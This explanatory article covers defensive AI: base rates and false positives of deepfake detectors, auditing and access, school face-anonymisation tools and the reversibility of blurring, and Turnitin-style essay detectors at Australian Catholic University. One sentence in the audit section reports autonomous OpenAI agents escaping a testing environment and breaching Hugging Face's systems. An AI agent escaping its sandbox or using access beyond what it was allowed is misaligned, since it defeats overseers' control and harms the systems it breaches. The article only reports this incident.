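# Who checks the AI that institutions use against AI-generated harm

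## What defensive AI is and how its errors are measured

Defensive AI is any AI system designed to prevent, detect or block harm done with another AI system. It has grown alongside generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video on request and which almost anyone can now misuse. The harms include deepfakes (images, videos or audio recordings, made or altered by AI, that falsely depict a person), sexual images of real people, and AI-written coursework submitted by students. Schools, universities, police forces and online platforms have responded with AI tools.

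Anonymisation software makes a copy of a picture with the faces blurred, pixelated or replaced, which is meant to make the people in it unidentifiable. A detector scores how likely it is that AI made a text, image, video or recording. A filter checks a request to a generative system, or that system's output, and either passes it on or blocks it.

### Why institutions turn to machines

Much of the case for automation rests on volume. The UK government, in *government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, gives an estimate of 8 million deepfakes shared in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact, in *What's the harm?* (2026), reported that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. To find such files, a platform must also examine genuine uploads, so the work grows with the total number of uploads.

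Fakes are also quick to make. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a collection of AI-generated videos of people speaking in public. The fastest open model they used produced a five-second clip in about three minutes on one graphics processor. Thorough authentication takes more resources than generation (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026, *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*), so an institution that examines every file by hand soon falls behind.

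Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that people's accuracy at telling AI-generated media from real media generally clustered around chance, with somewhat better results for voices. Only 8 of the 34 accuracy estimates were clearly above 50%. In *DF26*, Shykula and colleagues tested viewers who were mostly students at technical universities. They identified 52.6% of the AI videos and 76.0% of the real ones correctly. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people equal numbers of real and AI clips, and they judged 60% correctly. Clips animated from a still image were the easiest to spot in *Synthetic Realities* but generally the hardest in *DF26*, so the result probably depends a good deal on the generator and the scene.

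There is some contrary evidence from a preregistered study, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), in which participants classified both faces and voices significantly better than chance. However, people who perform better than chance can still be wrong four times in ten.

The most direct argument for using automated detectors comes from the results for one generator in *DF26*. Viewers flagged 25.2% of its clips as fake, about as often as they flagged genuine footage (24.0%), which suggests that they saw nothing wrong with the fakes. Several detectors separated the same clips from real video fairly well, although most detectors in the study performed close to chance across the whole collection.

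### Error rates and base rates

A detector scores each item and flags or blocks those that score above a threshold someone has chosen. Gazis and colleagues mention human review, removal of the item and a ban on posting as possible consequences of a flag.

With a threshold in place, two rates describe the tool. Sensitivity is the share of AI-made items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. A tester measures both on files whose origin is already known. A teacher or moderator who looks at a flagged file does not know its origin, and needs a different number: precision, the share of flagged items that really are AI-made. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all checked items that really are AI-made:

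precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 files are fake, and that a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine files. Only 90 of the 585 flagged files are fake, so precision is about 15%, and anyone who treats a flag as proof will be wrong about 85% of the time. If half of the 10,000 files are fake, the same tool at the same threshold flags 4,500 fakes and 250 genuine files, and precision is about 95%.

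A better tool reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with a false positive rate of 1% and fakes still at 1% of files, precision reaches only about 48%. It calls accuracy on a balanced test, with equal numbers of real and fake files, a poor guide to performance in deployment. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same error rates to a stream in which one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, and precision drops to 8.3%. Raising it to about 47% requires a false positive rate of 0.1%. When fakes become ten times rarer, the false positive rate must also fall about tenfold to keep precision the same.

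Where an institution puts a detector therefore matters as much as which detector it buys. Material that reaches Full Fact is already under suspicion. At a base rate of one in four, the tool with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would have about 86% precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends checks at high-value decision points for this reason, and adds that more false alarms may be justified when they prompt a call back before a large money transfer than when they block routine calls.

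The same arithmetic applies to human judgement. The viewers in *DF26* had, in effect, a sensitivity of 52.6% and a false positive rate of 24%, which at a base rate of 1% gives a precision of about 2%. But they saw muted five-second clips with no context. A reviewer who can trace a file's source or question the person who sent it should do better.

Unflagged files need the same care. In the first example, 10 of the 9,415 unflagged files are fake. In the half-fake example, 500 of 5,250 are fake, nearly one in ten, so the setting where flags are most reliable is also where unflagged files are most likely to be fake. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes a related paradox in which the better a detector performs, the more people believe it, and the more damage its missed fakes can do.

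### Moving the threshold

An institution can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more fakes. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. The table uses the same 10,000 files, 100 of them fake, and adds two hypothetical threshold settings to the one above.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
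| Low | 98% | 15% | 98 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 60 | about 50 | 55% |

Which row is best depends on how the flags will be used. A moderator who only wants a list of files to check might accept the middle setting. Even the high setting is weak evidence for a disciplinary charge, since nearly half of the work it flags is genuine. Jia and colleagues likewise write that a score may be enough to prioritise review but far too weak for a public accusation.

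Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the chance that it scores a random fake above a random genuine item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The detectors that did fairly well on the hard-to-see clips in *DF26* had AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't account for the base rate or the threshold a customer will use. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) also reports sensitivity at a false positive rate of 1%, because a detector with a strong AUC can be unusable at a conservative threshold. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), for example, a detector called DRCT ranked fakes above real images better than any other open-source model in the comparison, yet missed many fakes at its default threshold.

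Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead. Fakes make up 79% of the *VendorBench-100* images, so a program that always answered "fake" would be 79% accurate but useless. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single image detector with an ensemble of several. At a base rate of 1%, the single detector's precision was 57% and the ensemble's was 13%, because the ensemble's false positive rate was more than nine times as high. The paper advises users to derive thresholds from their own base rate.

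Users may also read the score as a probability. Gazis and colleagues call a detector calibrated when its scores match the real chance of manipulation, but calibration depends on the mix of files too. If a detector is calibrated on a test set in which half the items are fake, a score of 0.9 there means a 90% chance that the item is fake. In a stream where one item in 100 is fake, the same score means a chance of about 8%.

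Most of this also applies to filters, with harmful requests in place of fakes and legitimate requests in place of genuine files. Anonymisation software makes different errors. It may miss a face or leave enough of it for someone to recognise. A related technique makes small changes to a picture so that generators cannot easily imitate it. According to Jia and colleagues, its test results hold only for the models and processing steps tested and do not establish permanent protection.

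### Who checks the tool

An audit is an examination of a tool against stated criteria by someone who can report that the tool failed. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires an external audit to reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, that others can act on.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a vendor examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the buying institution, or someone it hires, tests whether the product meets the contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent outsider examines the product. People don't always use these labels consistently, and some would call a consultant on the vendor's payroll a third party.

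Vendors have a fair claim to check their own systems first, because they know them best. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of AI systems built from several components, found that nearly 75% used an internal approach, and suggests that access to data and models may explain why. But vendors have a conflict of interest. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting reports about an audit that the consultancy ORCAA did for HireVue, a maker of hiring software, as an example of what can happen when the audited company manages publication.

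### What an auditor needs

An auditor first needs access to the tool. How much depends on the question, and an auditor who has to verify the vendor's answers needs more than one who trusts them. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of small classifiers that they had trained themselves. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, and more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model. In another, the auditor had to work out whether the developer had reported the model's real response to a query or swapped in its response to a different input. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for that task.

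Vendors resist giving outsiders deep access to their systems because they want to protect trade secrets and personal data. Makers of detectors also worry that attackers who can query a detector freely can learn how to fool it. Young and colleagues recommend giving access only to trusted partners, capping the number of queries, and withholding confidence scores. These restrictions are sensible security, but they limit outside testing. An auditor who sees only "real" or "fake" can measure the detector's errors at the vendor's chosen threshold but not at any other.

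Test files have to be representative of those the institution receives, coming from the same sorts of people and devices and with the same compression. There also have to be enough of them. If a detector flags none of 300 genuine files, an auditor can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 1%.

That limit applies to each group separately, and an auditor needs error rates by group because an average can hide a large difference between groups. Raji and colleagues recount that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition for years without measuring demographic differences. It later emerged that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

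Logs of real decisions show which threshold the institution used, how many items the tool flagged and what happened to the people concerned. They also allow a rough estimate of the base rate, which no laboratory test can supply:

base rate = (share of items flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the first worked example, the tool flagged 5.85% of the files, and the formula gives the correct 1%. If the auditor had wrongly put the false positive rate at 4%, the formula would give about 2%, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the test used to measure the tool's error rates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about the largest AI developers, recommends giving auditors tools to inspect logs, access to relevant staff, and agreements that spell out their rights.

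Those rights should include freedom to publish. Goyal and colleagues describe a narrow arrangement. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

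### Five questions for every tool

A tool with good error rates can still hold data it does not need, or leave nobody responsible when it is wrong. Five questions cover both the measurements and the arrangements around them:

1. What does the tool do, and what happens to a person after it flags, blocks or alters something?
2. How does it fail, how often, and for whom?
3. What data does it keep, for how long, and for what other uses?
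4. Could the institution stop using it, or has vendor lock-in set in, meaning costs of data, contract, habit or integration that hold it to a supplier it would otherwise leave?
5. Who tested it, and who answers for its mistakes?

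## Schools that hide pupils' faces to prevent deepfakes

In late 2025 blackmailers copied photographs of pupils from the website of a UK secondary school, used AI to turn them into sexual images, and sent these to the school, threatening to publish them unless it paid. Police asked the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and blocks sexual images of children online, to help stop the images from spreading. According to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Schools given advice on image safety to keep ahead of threat* (2026), IWF analysts confirmed that about 150 of the images were child sexual abuse material. The IWF created a hash of each one, a digital fingerprint that lets technology companies recognise and block copies.

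Hashes only help once someone has made the images and someone else has found them. Schools can also try to stop blackmailers from making the images by taking down pupils' photographs or hiding the faces in them. Companies such as Aidos, a British start-up, sell AI software that hides faces.

### How common the problem is

The IWF knows of other UK cases involving manipulated photos from school websites or social media accounts, according to PetaPixel's *UK Schools Told to Remove Children's Photos as Criminals Use AI* (2026). The UK Safer Internet Centre said in May 2026 that this kind of blackmail did not yet appear to be widespread, although police and child safety groups expected more of it.

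Surveys give much higher figures. Nearly a quarter of 250 teachers said the problem had already affected their school, according to The Independent's *UK schools blackmailed with sexualised AI deepfakes of pupils, experts warn* (2026). The newspaper did not say who commissioned the survey. The results came out on the day Aidos announced its tool, which is a reason to ask whether Aidos paid for the survey but doesn't prove that it did.

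Aidos, which sells a remedy for the misuse of pupils' images, did commission a survey the following month. The polling company Censuswide questioned 500 primary and secondary headteachers between 5 and 11 June. In Aidos' *In Plain Sight* (2026), 49% of them report misuse or manipulation of pupils' images, or an attempt at extortion. The phrase "more than two in five heads" in Schools Week's *Heads ask for more help on how to conquer misuse* (2026) refers to the same 49%.

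The figure may still be right, but "misuse" is a very broad category. It could cover a pupil who turned a classmate's photo into a joke as well as a criminal who demanded a ransom. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two surveys, since with random samples each would have a margin of error of only about four or five percentage points. Heads probably hear of incidents that most of their teachers don't, and the questions may have differed. Neither result shows how many schools blackmailers have approached.

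In another survey, about a different harm, almost one in four secondary teachers said that a pupil at their school had made an AI-generated sexual image of a classmate, according to Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*. Pupils have plenty of their own photos of each other, so changing the school's website would do little to stop this.

### Guidance without a standard

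The UK Online Harms Early Warning Working Group, whose members include the IWF, the children's charity NSPCC and the National Crime Agency, updated its advice to schools in May 2026. In *Protecting your setting's images from AI manipulation and abuse*, the group asks schools to consider whether they need pictures of children at all. If they do, it suggests taking photos from a distance or over the shoulder, blurring images and lowering the resolution. It advises schools to leave out full names and to strip metadata, the hidden information in a file that can reveal where and when someone took a picture.

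Some reports made the Working Group's advice sound stricter than it is. An IWF summary of press coverage, *UK schools should remove pupils’ online photos as AI blackmail threat grows* (2026), reports that experts recommend schools remove identifiable pictures or consider not using them at all. The Working Group's checklist mostly uses the word "consider", and it does not forbid schools from continuing to publish pupils' faces.

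The checklist also mentions "protective software solutions", such as watermarking, metadata scrubbing and "immunisation" tools. The group sets no standard for any of them. It doesn't specify how strong a blur should be, name an immunisation product or describe a test that a tool should pass. It does link to a guide on removing metadata.

Immunisation means the small changes, mentioned earlier, that make a picture hard for generators to imitate. AI developers can make a model more resistant to one type of alteration by training it on examples of that type, according to equalAIs, an MIT project on such alterations. New types may still work, but a school can't add them to a photo that a stranger has already downloaded, so protection that worked on the day of publication may fail a year later. Parents can already remove watermarks from school pictures with AI photo apps, and Salaam (2026), in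 *The hidden risks of AI photo apps*, wants schools to warn them about doing so.

The Department for Education has been no more specific. In its training module on AI, it tells school leaders to consider their approach to sharing images publicly and to take account of the whole school community's views, according to Schools Week's *More schools fear blackmail over pupil images posted online*. A school that wants to buy anonymisation software therefore has almost no official help in telling a good product from a bad one.

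### How the software hides a face

A staff member chooses a photo, and a face-detection model marks the area around each face. The software then alters those areas. Someone should check the result before the school saves a copy without metadata and publishes it.

Face-finding models can run on ordinary computers. Harvey's *DFACE.app* describes a free tool that runs in a web browser and can process up to 1,000 faces in one image, including faces only 10 pixels wide. It covers each face with a block of colour, a blur or an emoji.

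There are four main ways to alter the marked area:

- A solid box removes everything in it.
- Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it.
- Pixelation divides the area into blocks and fills each block with its average colour.
- Replacement uses a generative model to paint a new face.

Aidos replaces each face with a new one that, according to The Independent, matches the lighting, skin tone and context of the original. Anonemo, a rival product still in pre-release development in mid-2026, uses a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that fills in a missing part of a picture.

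Replacing pupils' faces appeals to schools because a sports day photo still shows smiling children, whereas black boxes over their faces would make it look sinister. The price is also low. HMC's *Aidos* (2025), an exhibitor listing from a conference for heads of independent schools, gives an annual subscription of £250. By 2026 the price was £295 and more than 75 UK schools were using the product, according to the Tech4Good Awards' *Aidos* (2026), a profile of the company as a finalist.

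### Missed faces

All these methods depend on finding the face first. Suppose that a model finds 99% of faces and that each face is an independent trial. The chance that it misses at least one face in a photo of *n* pupils is:

chance of an exposed face = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a model finds 99% of faces and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one face in a class photo of 30 pupils is about 26%. Over ten such photos, the chance is about 95%. To bring the chance for a single class photo below 1%, the model would have to find roughly 99.97% of faces.

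Real misses aren't independent. A model is more likely to miss a child who is turning away, standing in shadow or half hidden behind a friend, and it may miss several children in a badly lit photo. That tends to concentrate the misses in fewer photos, but the average is still 0.3 exposed faces per photo of 30 pupils.

If a human reviewer catches nine out of ten missed faces, the chance of an exposed face in the class photo falls from 26% to about 3%. But review is tedious, and someone who has looked at fifty clean photos may not look hard at the next one. Anonemo requires staff to complete a checklist before they export a picture, and its *DPO / DPIA summary* (2026) lists missed faces among the things a person must look for.

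A school could run its own trial, but even 300 faces without a miss would not rule out a miss rate just under 1%, which would put the risk close to the 26% above. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 faces without a miss, a test that a vendor can run much more easily than a school.

The miss rate may also differ between groups of children. If a tool found 99% of faces overall but only 95% in a group that makes up a tenth of the school, it would find about 99.4% of everyone else's and leave children in the smaller group exposed nine times as often. Project Aria, a Meta research programme that uses camera glasses, reports that it evaluates its face-blurring tool by skin tone, gender, age and country. Its developers tuned that tool for video from the wearer's point of view, so good results there would not show how well it works at a school assembly. Schools need a similar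 breakdown for photographs of children.

### Reversing a blur

A blurred face can look unrecognisable but still contain most of the information needed to rebuild it. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could recover from obscured images. They used handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and vehicle number plates because they had ethical concerns about measuring recognition of real people. They obscured each image and had a computer model try to read it, then attempted to reconstruct the original and had the model read the result.

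The table gives the share of digits or characters that the model read correctly, before and after reconstruction.

| Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Number plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker blur | 48% → 80% | 57% → 84% | 35% → 88% |
| Stronger blur | 13% → 59% | 30% → 55% | 26% → 60% |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 blocks | 24% → 23% | 26% → 26% | 25% → 25% |

Reconstruction undid much of the blurring but had no useful effect on the pixelation. The plate reader scored 25% on the pixelated plates, barely above the roughly 22% it scored when a single block of colour covered the whole plate.

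Pixelation hides faces better than blurring because it discards more information. Blurring spreads the detail of a face over neighbouring pixels. With perfect numerical precision, two different faces would always produce different blurs, so in principle someone could work back from the blur to the face. Common software rounds the numbers, which loses some information, but in these tests it didn't lose enough to prevent this. Pixelation into a 4 × 4 grid leaves only 16 colours. A vast number of different faces would produce the same 16 colours, so an attacker can't tell which was the original.

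The test favoured the attacker, who knew exactly which software and settings had produced the blur. Schools also tend to resize and compress photos before publishing them, which would probably make reconstruction harder. Still, a school that follows the Working Group's suggestion to use blurred images cannot tell from the guidance whether its blur is strong enough. Coarse pixelation or a solid box is safer and costs nothing extra.

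Pixelation is less effective when there are only a few possible answers. In a second experiment, Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a model on obscured digits labelled with the correct answers. With 4 × 4 blocks, it identified 84% of the handwritten digits and 55% of the house numbers. With 2 × 2 blocks, it identified 51% and 24%. A class of 30 also has few possible answers, so someone who already had photos of every pupil might be able to identify them in a finely pixelated picture. That would be a loss of privacy, but it would not give a blackmailer a usable face that they didn't already have.

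### Recognising a child after replacement

Vendors of face replacement say that their method avoids these problems. In *AI face creator for photo anonymization*, PiktID promises that nobody can retrieve the original face because, "unlike blurring or pixelation", replacement removes the data entirely. The contrast with blurring is fair, but PiktID exaggerates the contrast with pixelation, since *Privacy Blur* found that coarse pixelation also resists reconstruction.

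A replacement can be irreversible and still look like the child. If the new face keeps the skin tone, expression and head shape, and the hair is unchanged, a classmate may recognise the pupil immediately. Aidos has described its product in different ways. The conference listing said that it "subtly alters student identities", while The Independent described a complete replacement. A subtle alteration keeps more of the photo's atmosphere, and probably more of the child's likeness. According to Anonemo's *Show real school life, with a more careful publishing workflow*, the company plans to let schools choose a low or high difference from the original, and whether to replace only the face or the whole head.

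According to the Tech4Good Awards profile, Aidos makes children unrecognisable to facial recognition tools and deepfake systems. The only test the profile cites is a usability test, in which the software cut processing time by about 90% compared with manual redaction. That saving is useful to a busy school office, but it doesn't show whether the protection works.

A suitable test would be fairly easy to design. An examiner would replace the faces in photographs of volunteers, run facial recognition on the results against a collection that includes the originals, and report how often the software identified the right person. People who know the volunteers should also try to identify them, because they use cues that software may ignore. The examiner would also need to check whether the generator ever produces the face of another real person. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that replacement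 can raise privacy problems of its own, depending on the pictures used to train the generator.

Even a perfect replacement face only stops a stranger from using that copy of the photo to make a sexual image with a real pupil's face. The stranger could still manipulate the altered picture, which may show the school's uniform and buildings, and use the result to threaten the school. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warns that school identifiers can make fabricated content look more realistic.

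### What remains visible

A caption that names the winner of the under-12 long jump identifies her even if software has hidden her face. In its *Non-statutory guidance on the use of pupil identifiable imagery in public-facing media*, Hampshire Improvement and Advisory Service, which advises schools in the county, lists other details that can identify a pupil, including house teams, sports fixtures, certificates and location tags. It also says that merely revealing which school a child attends may be dangerous if the child is, for example, in care or protected by a court order.

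Anonemo tells schools that pupils may still be identifiable from their names, uniforms, badges or the context of an event, none of which face-finding software will detect. It also says that no one should describe the product as a guarantee of anonymity. This is more careful than calling pupils "unrecognisable", and a school would do well to use similar wording when it explains the software to parents.

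Changing a photo on a school's website also leaves older copies unaltered. A photo that has been online for three years may also be in an archived newsletter, a search engine's results or a stranger's collection. In the Aidos survey, 34% of heads said they updated their published pictures every year and 52% said every two to three years, according to Schools Week. Hampshire's advisers recommend that schools audit old news posts, PDFs and prospectus pages as well as the current website.

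Software that hides only the pupils in a group photo does not protect teachers, who also need protection. Between January and March 2026, eSafety received more than 100 reports about anonymous accounts that targeted schools and their staff. Almost all of the accounts used images taken from schools' own websites or social media. The material included face swaps and AI-generated dance videos, and current or former students were often thought to be responsible.

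### Where the original photo goes

To hide a face, the software has to receive a picture of it. If the software runs on a company's servers, the school has to send that company identifiable photographs of children. The main alternative is software that runs on the school's own computer.

The makers of three tools describe the arrangements as follows.

| Tool | Where processing happens | What happens to the photo |
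|---|---|---|
| PiktID | On the company's servers, after an upload | The company keeps it for 24 hours unless the customer chooses longer |
| Anonemo | On the school's computer, offline after installation | The original stays in the school's folder, and the app is meant to delete temporary files after export if cleanup is on |
| Harvey's DFACE | In the user's web browser | It never leaves the device |

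A school can fairly easily check a claim that software works offline. A technician can disconnect the computer from the network and see whether the software still runs, or monitor what it sends while connected. With a cloud service, a school has to take the company's word that it deletes files after 24 hours, or rely on someone with access to its systems. Running the software locally leaves fewer organisations holding the pictures, though a badly protected school laptop may be less secure than a well-run data centre. Customers sign in to Aidos through a website, so before uploading anything a school should ask the company where processing takes place, how long it keeps originals and whether it uses them to train its models.

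These tools can hide children's faces without identifying the children. They only have to detect a face, so they do not need a stored face scan like the one YouTube uses to search for copies of a person. A tool that hid only the children whose parents had objected would need some way to recognise them. The school would then hold biometric data on those children, even though their parents had asked for more privacy.

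Some systems are designed to make the hiding reversible. Researchers at Purdue University (2026) developed one that covers a face on the user's device before sending the picture to an AI editing service, then puts the real face back when the edited picture returns. The service never sees the real face. A school might want a similar system so that it could give parents an unaltered copy, but anyone who obtained the stored face, or the key to it, could also restore the picture.

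The same applies in practice to tools that vendors call irreversible, because the word describes only the published copy. The original usually remains on a school drive, where anyone with access can undo the protection without attacking the software. The 24-hour limit at a cloud company also means little if the school keeps the photo for ten years. Deleting originals would solve this, but the school would lose its own record of the event and could not process the photo again if a better method came along.

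### The school's legal duties

Under UK data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A school is the controller of the photographs it takes and publishes. A company that receives them to replace the faces would normally be the school's processor, and must act on its instructions under a contract. Anonemo expects the school to remain the controller. It says that its own company would need a separate assessment only if a support request involved more than ordinary business contact details.

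Processors often use subcontractors, for example to host their servers. A model contract clause from Warwickshire County Council makes the processor fully liable to the school for whatever its subcontractors do. The school still has its own responsibilities to the families.

The Department for Education sets out many of those responsibilities in *Taking and using photos and videos, and using CCTV in schools*. A school needs a lawful basis for using an identifiable photo, such as consent or its legitimate interests. If it relies on consent, it must stop using the photo when a parent or pupil withdraws that consent. It should also check that existing permissions cover new uses, including AI tools. A 2022 consent form that allows photos on the website may not cover sending them to a company that generates faces. Only 43% of the heads in the Aidos survey said their consent process addressed the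 risk of deepfakes.

The department also recommends asking pupils directly once they can understand how the school may use their images, often from about age 13. The law sets no fixed age, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Picture perfect*, and the decision depends on each pupil's understanding.

Data protection rules still apply when a school anonymises photos. They cover people who can be identified, and the school handles identifiable photos until the software alters them. The published version is also still personal data if a name or a badge identifies the pupil. If parents have opted out and the school replaces their child's face instead of leaving the picture out, the child's privacy depends on how well the software works.

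When schools introduce new systems or platforms, the department tells them to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the privacy risks and how the school will reduce them. For face anonymisation, a useful assessment would trace a photo from the camera to the website and list everyone who can see the original. It would set out what happens when the software misses a face, who checks for that and how quickly the school can take a picture down. It should also explain why a photo without faces wouldn't serve the same purpose.

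The school writes the impact assessment itself, usually from information that the vendor supplies, so the assessment is not an audit. Anonemo publishes a summary to help schools with this and adds that it does not replace the school's own assessment. If the vendor has never measured how often people can recognise a replaced face, the school can complete the assessment without knowing. No one else in the process is responsible for finding out, and the school answers to parents if the protection fails.

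### Publishing no faces at all

The simplest alternative is to photograph pupils from behind, or show their hands and their work. Cedars Upper School in Bedfordshire tends to do this for younger pupils, its marketing officer told Schools Week. Hampshire's advisers suggest that schools consider doing the same for all public media and share identifiable photos with parents through a secure portal. They reason that publishing carefully chosen photos used to be a proportionate risk, but AI has changed the balance.

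Photographing pupils from behind requires no face-finding model or outside company. Staff can make mistakes, but a photo taken from behind never contained the pupils' faces, so an attacker cannot restore them and the school has no original showing them to protect. Names and uniforms can still identify pupils. eSafety adds that posting no photos of pupils would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because other people may have put pictures of them online.

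The objection to hiding pupils' faces is that schools lose something they value. In the Aidos survey, 94% of heads said photography matters to their school's culture, identity and reputation. Claire Archibald of the law firm Browne Jacobson, which advises more than 1,300 UK schools, told Schools Week that there should not be a "sweeping removal of all imagery", and that schools should think strategically about why they publish each kind of picture. Anonemo, which has a product to sell, argues that removing all photos of pupils can make a school feel distant and weaken recruitment. This is plausible, because parents choosing a school want to see what life there is like.

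Face replacement only partly answers that objection. Prospective parents see a cheerful classroom, but none of the faces are pupils' faces, and the girl who won the long jump sees someone else's face on her body. A school that wants to celebrate her would do better to share the real photo with her family through a portal. An over-the-shoulder picture is often enough to show visitors the science lab. Replacement makes most sense for pictures that a school can't easily retake, such as an archive of past events, provided someone checks every face and the school tells people that the faces are artificial.

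Some schools have kept their photos online but tried to make them harder to copy. The Collegiate Trust, which runs a group of schools, removed the option to save images directly from a website and was working on disabling screenshots. This may put off a casual visitor, but it won't stop someone from photographing the screen.

A school should find it easy to stop using one of these products. The output is an ordinary image file, the subscription costs a few hundred pounds a year, and a school that cancels can start taking photographs without faces the next day. Habit may be a bigger obstacle than the contract. A school that is used to publishing realistic faces, and has built its website around them, will find it harder to go back to photographs of hands.

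## Universities that use AI detectors to accuse students

A text detector's mistake can lead a university to accuse an honest student of cheating, whereas a failure in face-hiding software exposes a pupil the school meant to protect. Universities still have good reason to want a detector that works, because a student can get a passable essay from a chatbot in seconds, and a degree means less if nobody knows who did the work.

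Many universities had long used Turnitin's software to find plagiarism when the company added an AI detector in 2023. Staff who open the plagiarism report can also see what percentage of the essay the detector classifies as AI-written.

### How a detector scores an essay

Several early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The detector runs the essay through a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. The detector records the probability *p* of each word that the writer actually chose. For *n* words:

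perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If the words of a three-word phrase have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. If the last word instead had a probability of 1/64, the perplexity would be 8. Chatbots tend to produce probable words, so low perplexity is some evidence of AI. Some detectors also use burstiness, which *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) describes as the variation in sentence length and structure. AI text tends to vary less.

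People write predictable prose too. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of someone writing in a second language, who may use a narrower vocabulary and familiar constructions. Writers on technical subjects tend to use standard phrases, and a careful writer may cut the unusual wording that would have raised the perplexity. The detector measures a real property of the text, but AI is only one possible cause of it.

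Many current detectors are trained classifiers. A developer collects human and AI texts, labels them, and adjusts a model until its scores separate the two groups. Pangram's developers also search for examples that their model gets wrong and use them in further training, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025). This can make a model less likely to flag plain human prose as AI-written. It also makes a score harder to explain, because the model may combine thousands of small cues.

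Outsiders can't always tell which method a product uses. The research group Epoch AI says GPTZero, another commercial detector, relies on perplexity and burstiness, while *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* describes it as a classifier that works sentence by sentence. Brian Jabarian, an economist who has tested both products, said in Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* that users don't know how vendors built their algorithms.

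The percentage that a detector shows can also mislead. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might be a probability, a share of sentences or a rescaled model score. Turnitin's figure is the share of the text that its model predicts is AI-generated, so a Turnitin score of 84% doesn't mean there is an 84% chance that the student used AI.

### Referrals at Australian Catholic University

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The figures come from internal documents seen by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation,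 and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. She would not comment on how many students ACU had wrongly accused.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If there were 6,000 referrals and ACU confirmed every one it did not dismiss, it confirmed 4,500, about 2,250 of which had nothing to do with AI. But only about 600 referrals were unrelated to AI. Either the internal figures are too high, as Broadley said, or many AI referrals ended in some other finding, or many referrals ended in neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach.

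Nobody can tell from the published figures how many accusations were false. ACU may have dismissed some referrals because the student was honest and others because the evidence was thin, and it may have got some of the confirmed cases wrong. The figures also don't show how many referrals began with a Turnitin score, so nobody can use them to work out the detector's false positive rate.

The process could harm students even when ACU eventually cleared them. Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months to be cleared. In the meantime her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she missed out on a graduate job. A paramedic student, whose essay Turnitin had scored at 84%, submitted dozens of pages of evidence before ACU cleared him. Integrity officers had asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had ended.

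Turnitin warns customers that its detector may misidentify both human and AI text, and tells them not to penalise a student solely because of a score. Broadley said that ACU immediately dismissed any case that rested on the detector alone. Bergin writes that emails and other documents indicate the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. These accounts conflict, unless by "immediately" Broadley meant as soon as a case reached someone with the power to dismiss it.

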